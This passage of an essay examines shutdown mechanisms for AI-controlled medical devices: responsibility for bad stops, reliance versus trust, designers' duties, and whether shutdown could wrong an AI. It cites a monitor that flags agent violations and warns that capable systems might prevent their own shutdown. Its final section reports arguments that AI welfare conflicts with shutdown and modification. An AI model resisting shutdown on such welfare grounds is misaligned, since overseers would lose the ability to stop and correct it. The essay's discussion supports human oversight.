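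Someone also has to supply the right answers for the tests. If the pump's designers never thought about dying patients, they would mark 14 mg as a failure in their scenarios, and the core would shut down a model for getting the case right. The tests now depend on the designers' moral understanding, as the trigger did before, and can have the same omissions.

The case for checking early is still strong. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Conitzer warns that very capable systems may be able to prevent their own shutdown by the time anybody recognises the danger. Arnold and Scheutz want to keep the shutdown button as a back-up, which is also how ISO 13850 treats emergency stops.

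### Who answers for a bad stop

A mechanism that understands nothing can't be held responsible for its mistakes. In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that designers' intentions remain part of a computer system after they release it. She called such systems moral entities because they act on purposes that people gave them, but denied that they are moral agents because they form no intentions of their own. On this view, when the pump stops, its designers and the hospital that installed it are acting through it. Johnson and Verdicchio later argued against the idea that designers insert values into artefacts. The two positions are closer than they look, since both hold that a machine can't be considered apart from the people around it.

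Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and nobody fully foresees or controls a machine that keeps learning while in use. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict its choice, or the commander, who didn't make it. Blaming the weapon is pointless because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be responsible for killing in war.

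The pump's coded rule leaves no such gap. Anyone who read it could predict that the pump would stop at 14 mg, so the designers are responsible for the dying patient's pain. The hospital is also responsible if it ignored a manual that restricted the pump to surgical wards. In the case of the patient on two drugs, the designers are responsible for leaving out drug combinations, or at least for not warning the ward that they had.

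Matthias's argument applies better to a language model that decides when to stop, because its developers can't predict each mistake. But they can predict that it will make some, and somebody still decided to connect it to a pump. We similarly blame a man who lets an untrained dog off its lead beside a school, even though he can't foresee which child it will bite.

There may still be cases where everybody took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame. Even then, the patient's family is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation, and somebody has to fix the pump. A hospital can decide in advance who will do each of these things, whether or not anyone is at fault.

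Spreading responsibility is easier than assigning it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Taddeo and Floridi: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." This is true of most AI systems, but if a dozen people each hold a small share of the responsibility, each can leave it to the others to protect the next patient. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although any of them could have pressed the marked button beside them.

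In other cases nobody has the authority to act. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, somebody could usually have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear authority to. In the corresponding cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the means of stopping were mostly missing. These findings depend on how accurately the models coded the incidents, but they suggest that many missed stops aren't trigger failures.

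The opposite mistake is to give all the responsibility to the person nearest the machine. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame for a machine without really controlling it. An override could put a nurse in this position. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, found that restricting their choices can make decisions safer but risks weakening their moral responsibility. It warns that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, such as giving a nurse ten seconds, no chart and a button marked "confirm". If she approves a lethal rate under those conditions, most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen.

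### Relying on a mechanism and trusting a person

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not his goodwill. People can rely on a shutdown mechanism in the same way. Trusting a nurse means expecting more, because she has taken on a patient's care and can let him down.

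This affects what people can reasonably expect in unforeseen cases. A patient who trusts a nurse expects her to respond sensibly to things that neither of them has thought of. People should rely on a mechanism only in conditions for which there is evidence that it works. Someone who trusts a fail-safe as he would trust a nurse is likely to use it outside those conditions. In *Don't blame me*, participants who had a choice held the AI system partly responsible, along with themselves and its developer. The paper warns that overseers who see a machine as a moral agent may wrongly assume that its recommendations are based on moral considerations.

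Evidence for relying on a system includes tests in realistic conditions, a record in service, and an understanding of why its mechanism should keep behaving as it did in the tests. An inspector can understand the pump rule's mechanism by reading the rule. A language model's mechanism is much harder to understand, so relying on one requires more of the other evidence. Cave and colleagues think outcomes alone could justify relying on a system that only recommends patients for one cancer treatment, if deaths and unnecessary treatments both fell. They don't think this would be enough for a system that made every treatment decision in a hospital. People disagree about what counts as a good outcome there, so people would also need to hear the system's reasons.

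A stop that people seldom use also needs regular testing, because it can break without anybody noticing. Suppose the connection that lets staff stop the pumps fails about once in ten years. If the hospital tests it once a year, a fault will go unnoticed for six months on average, and the connection will be broken about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, it will be broken about 0.4% of the time.

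### What designers owe

If people should rely on a fail-safe only in conditions like those its designers considered, the designers have a duty to say what they considered. The pump's designers should record why they chose the limit, which the engineer who raised it to 100 never learned. They should also record that they chose it for surgical patients and that it does not account for other drugs. The point about other drugs is the most useful to the ward, because the nurses still have to watch for that danger themselves.

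Designers also have a duty to test the safe state as carefully as the trigger. Tests should continue after the pump stops, to find out how long different patients can go without the drug and what happens when the pump starts again. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, would let a system resume only when an accountable person authorises it. The proposal is purely conceptual and untested. It seems sensible after a real fault, but after a false stop, a patient in pain needs that person to be close by.

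The people who depend on the system need a fallback. Suppose the model goes down and 200 patients each need a nurse for five minutes to set their pump's rate by hand. With ten nurses free, the last patient waits an hour and forty minutes. If he can safely wait only thirty minutes, the hospital needs more nurses, or pumps that keep running at the last confirmed rate. The hospital can do this calculation before it buys the system. The model's developer should tell hospitals what kinds of stops to expect, since the developer may halt the model for reasons unrelated to them.

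Somebody has to decide who may override a stop, preferably before a nurse and a doctor disagree about it at a bedside. Whoever has that authority should be able to see the patient and have enough time to decide. The hospital should also make clear that it won't punish a nurse for reasonably overriding a stop or leaving it in place, even if the outcome is bad. Otherwise she will choose the option less likely to get her punished.

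Finally, each limit needs a review date and a named reviewer. If the date passes without a review, the old limit should probably stay in force while the hospital's managers have to explain the delay, because that puts the pressure on them and not on the patients. Events such as the arrival of a new drug or the opening of a new kind of ward should bring the review forward, and so should the nurses' own decisions. If nurses confirm the higher rate in 45 of 50 calls, the limit is probably wrong for their patients.

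### Whether shutdown could wrong the system

Some philosophers think that AI systems, as well as people, might have interests that shutdown could affect. If a system had experiences or cared about its own future, shutting it down permanently might harm it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites Long, Sebo and Sims, who argue that concern for AI welfare is in tension with familiar safety measures such as surveillance, modification and shutdown. It adds that restoring an earlier version may be routine administration for one kind of system, but for another it could end one subject and start a different one with a reconstruction of the first one's past.

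The main reason for doubt is the lack of good evidence that anyone is there to be harmed. The pump rule produces no statements about wanting to go on existing. A language model may produce them, but it learned from text written by people who wanted to go on existing, so it might do this whether or not it had any wants.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights for AI systems would be compatible with an off-switch if the law balanced them against other rights and provided due process. Operators can't wait for a hearing in an emergency, but they rarely need to delete the system. If an operator stops a model but keeps its weights, people can consider afterwards whether they owe it anything, and restart it if they decide they do.
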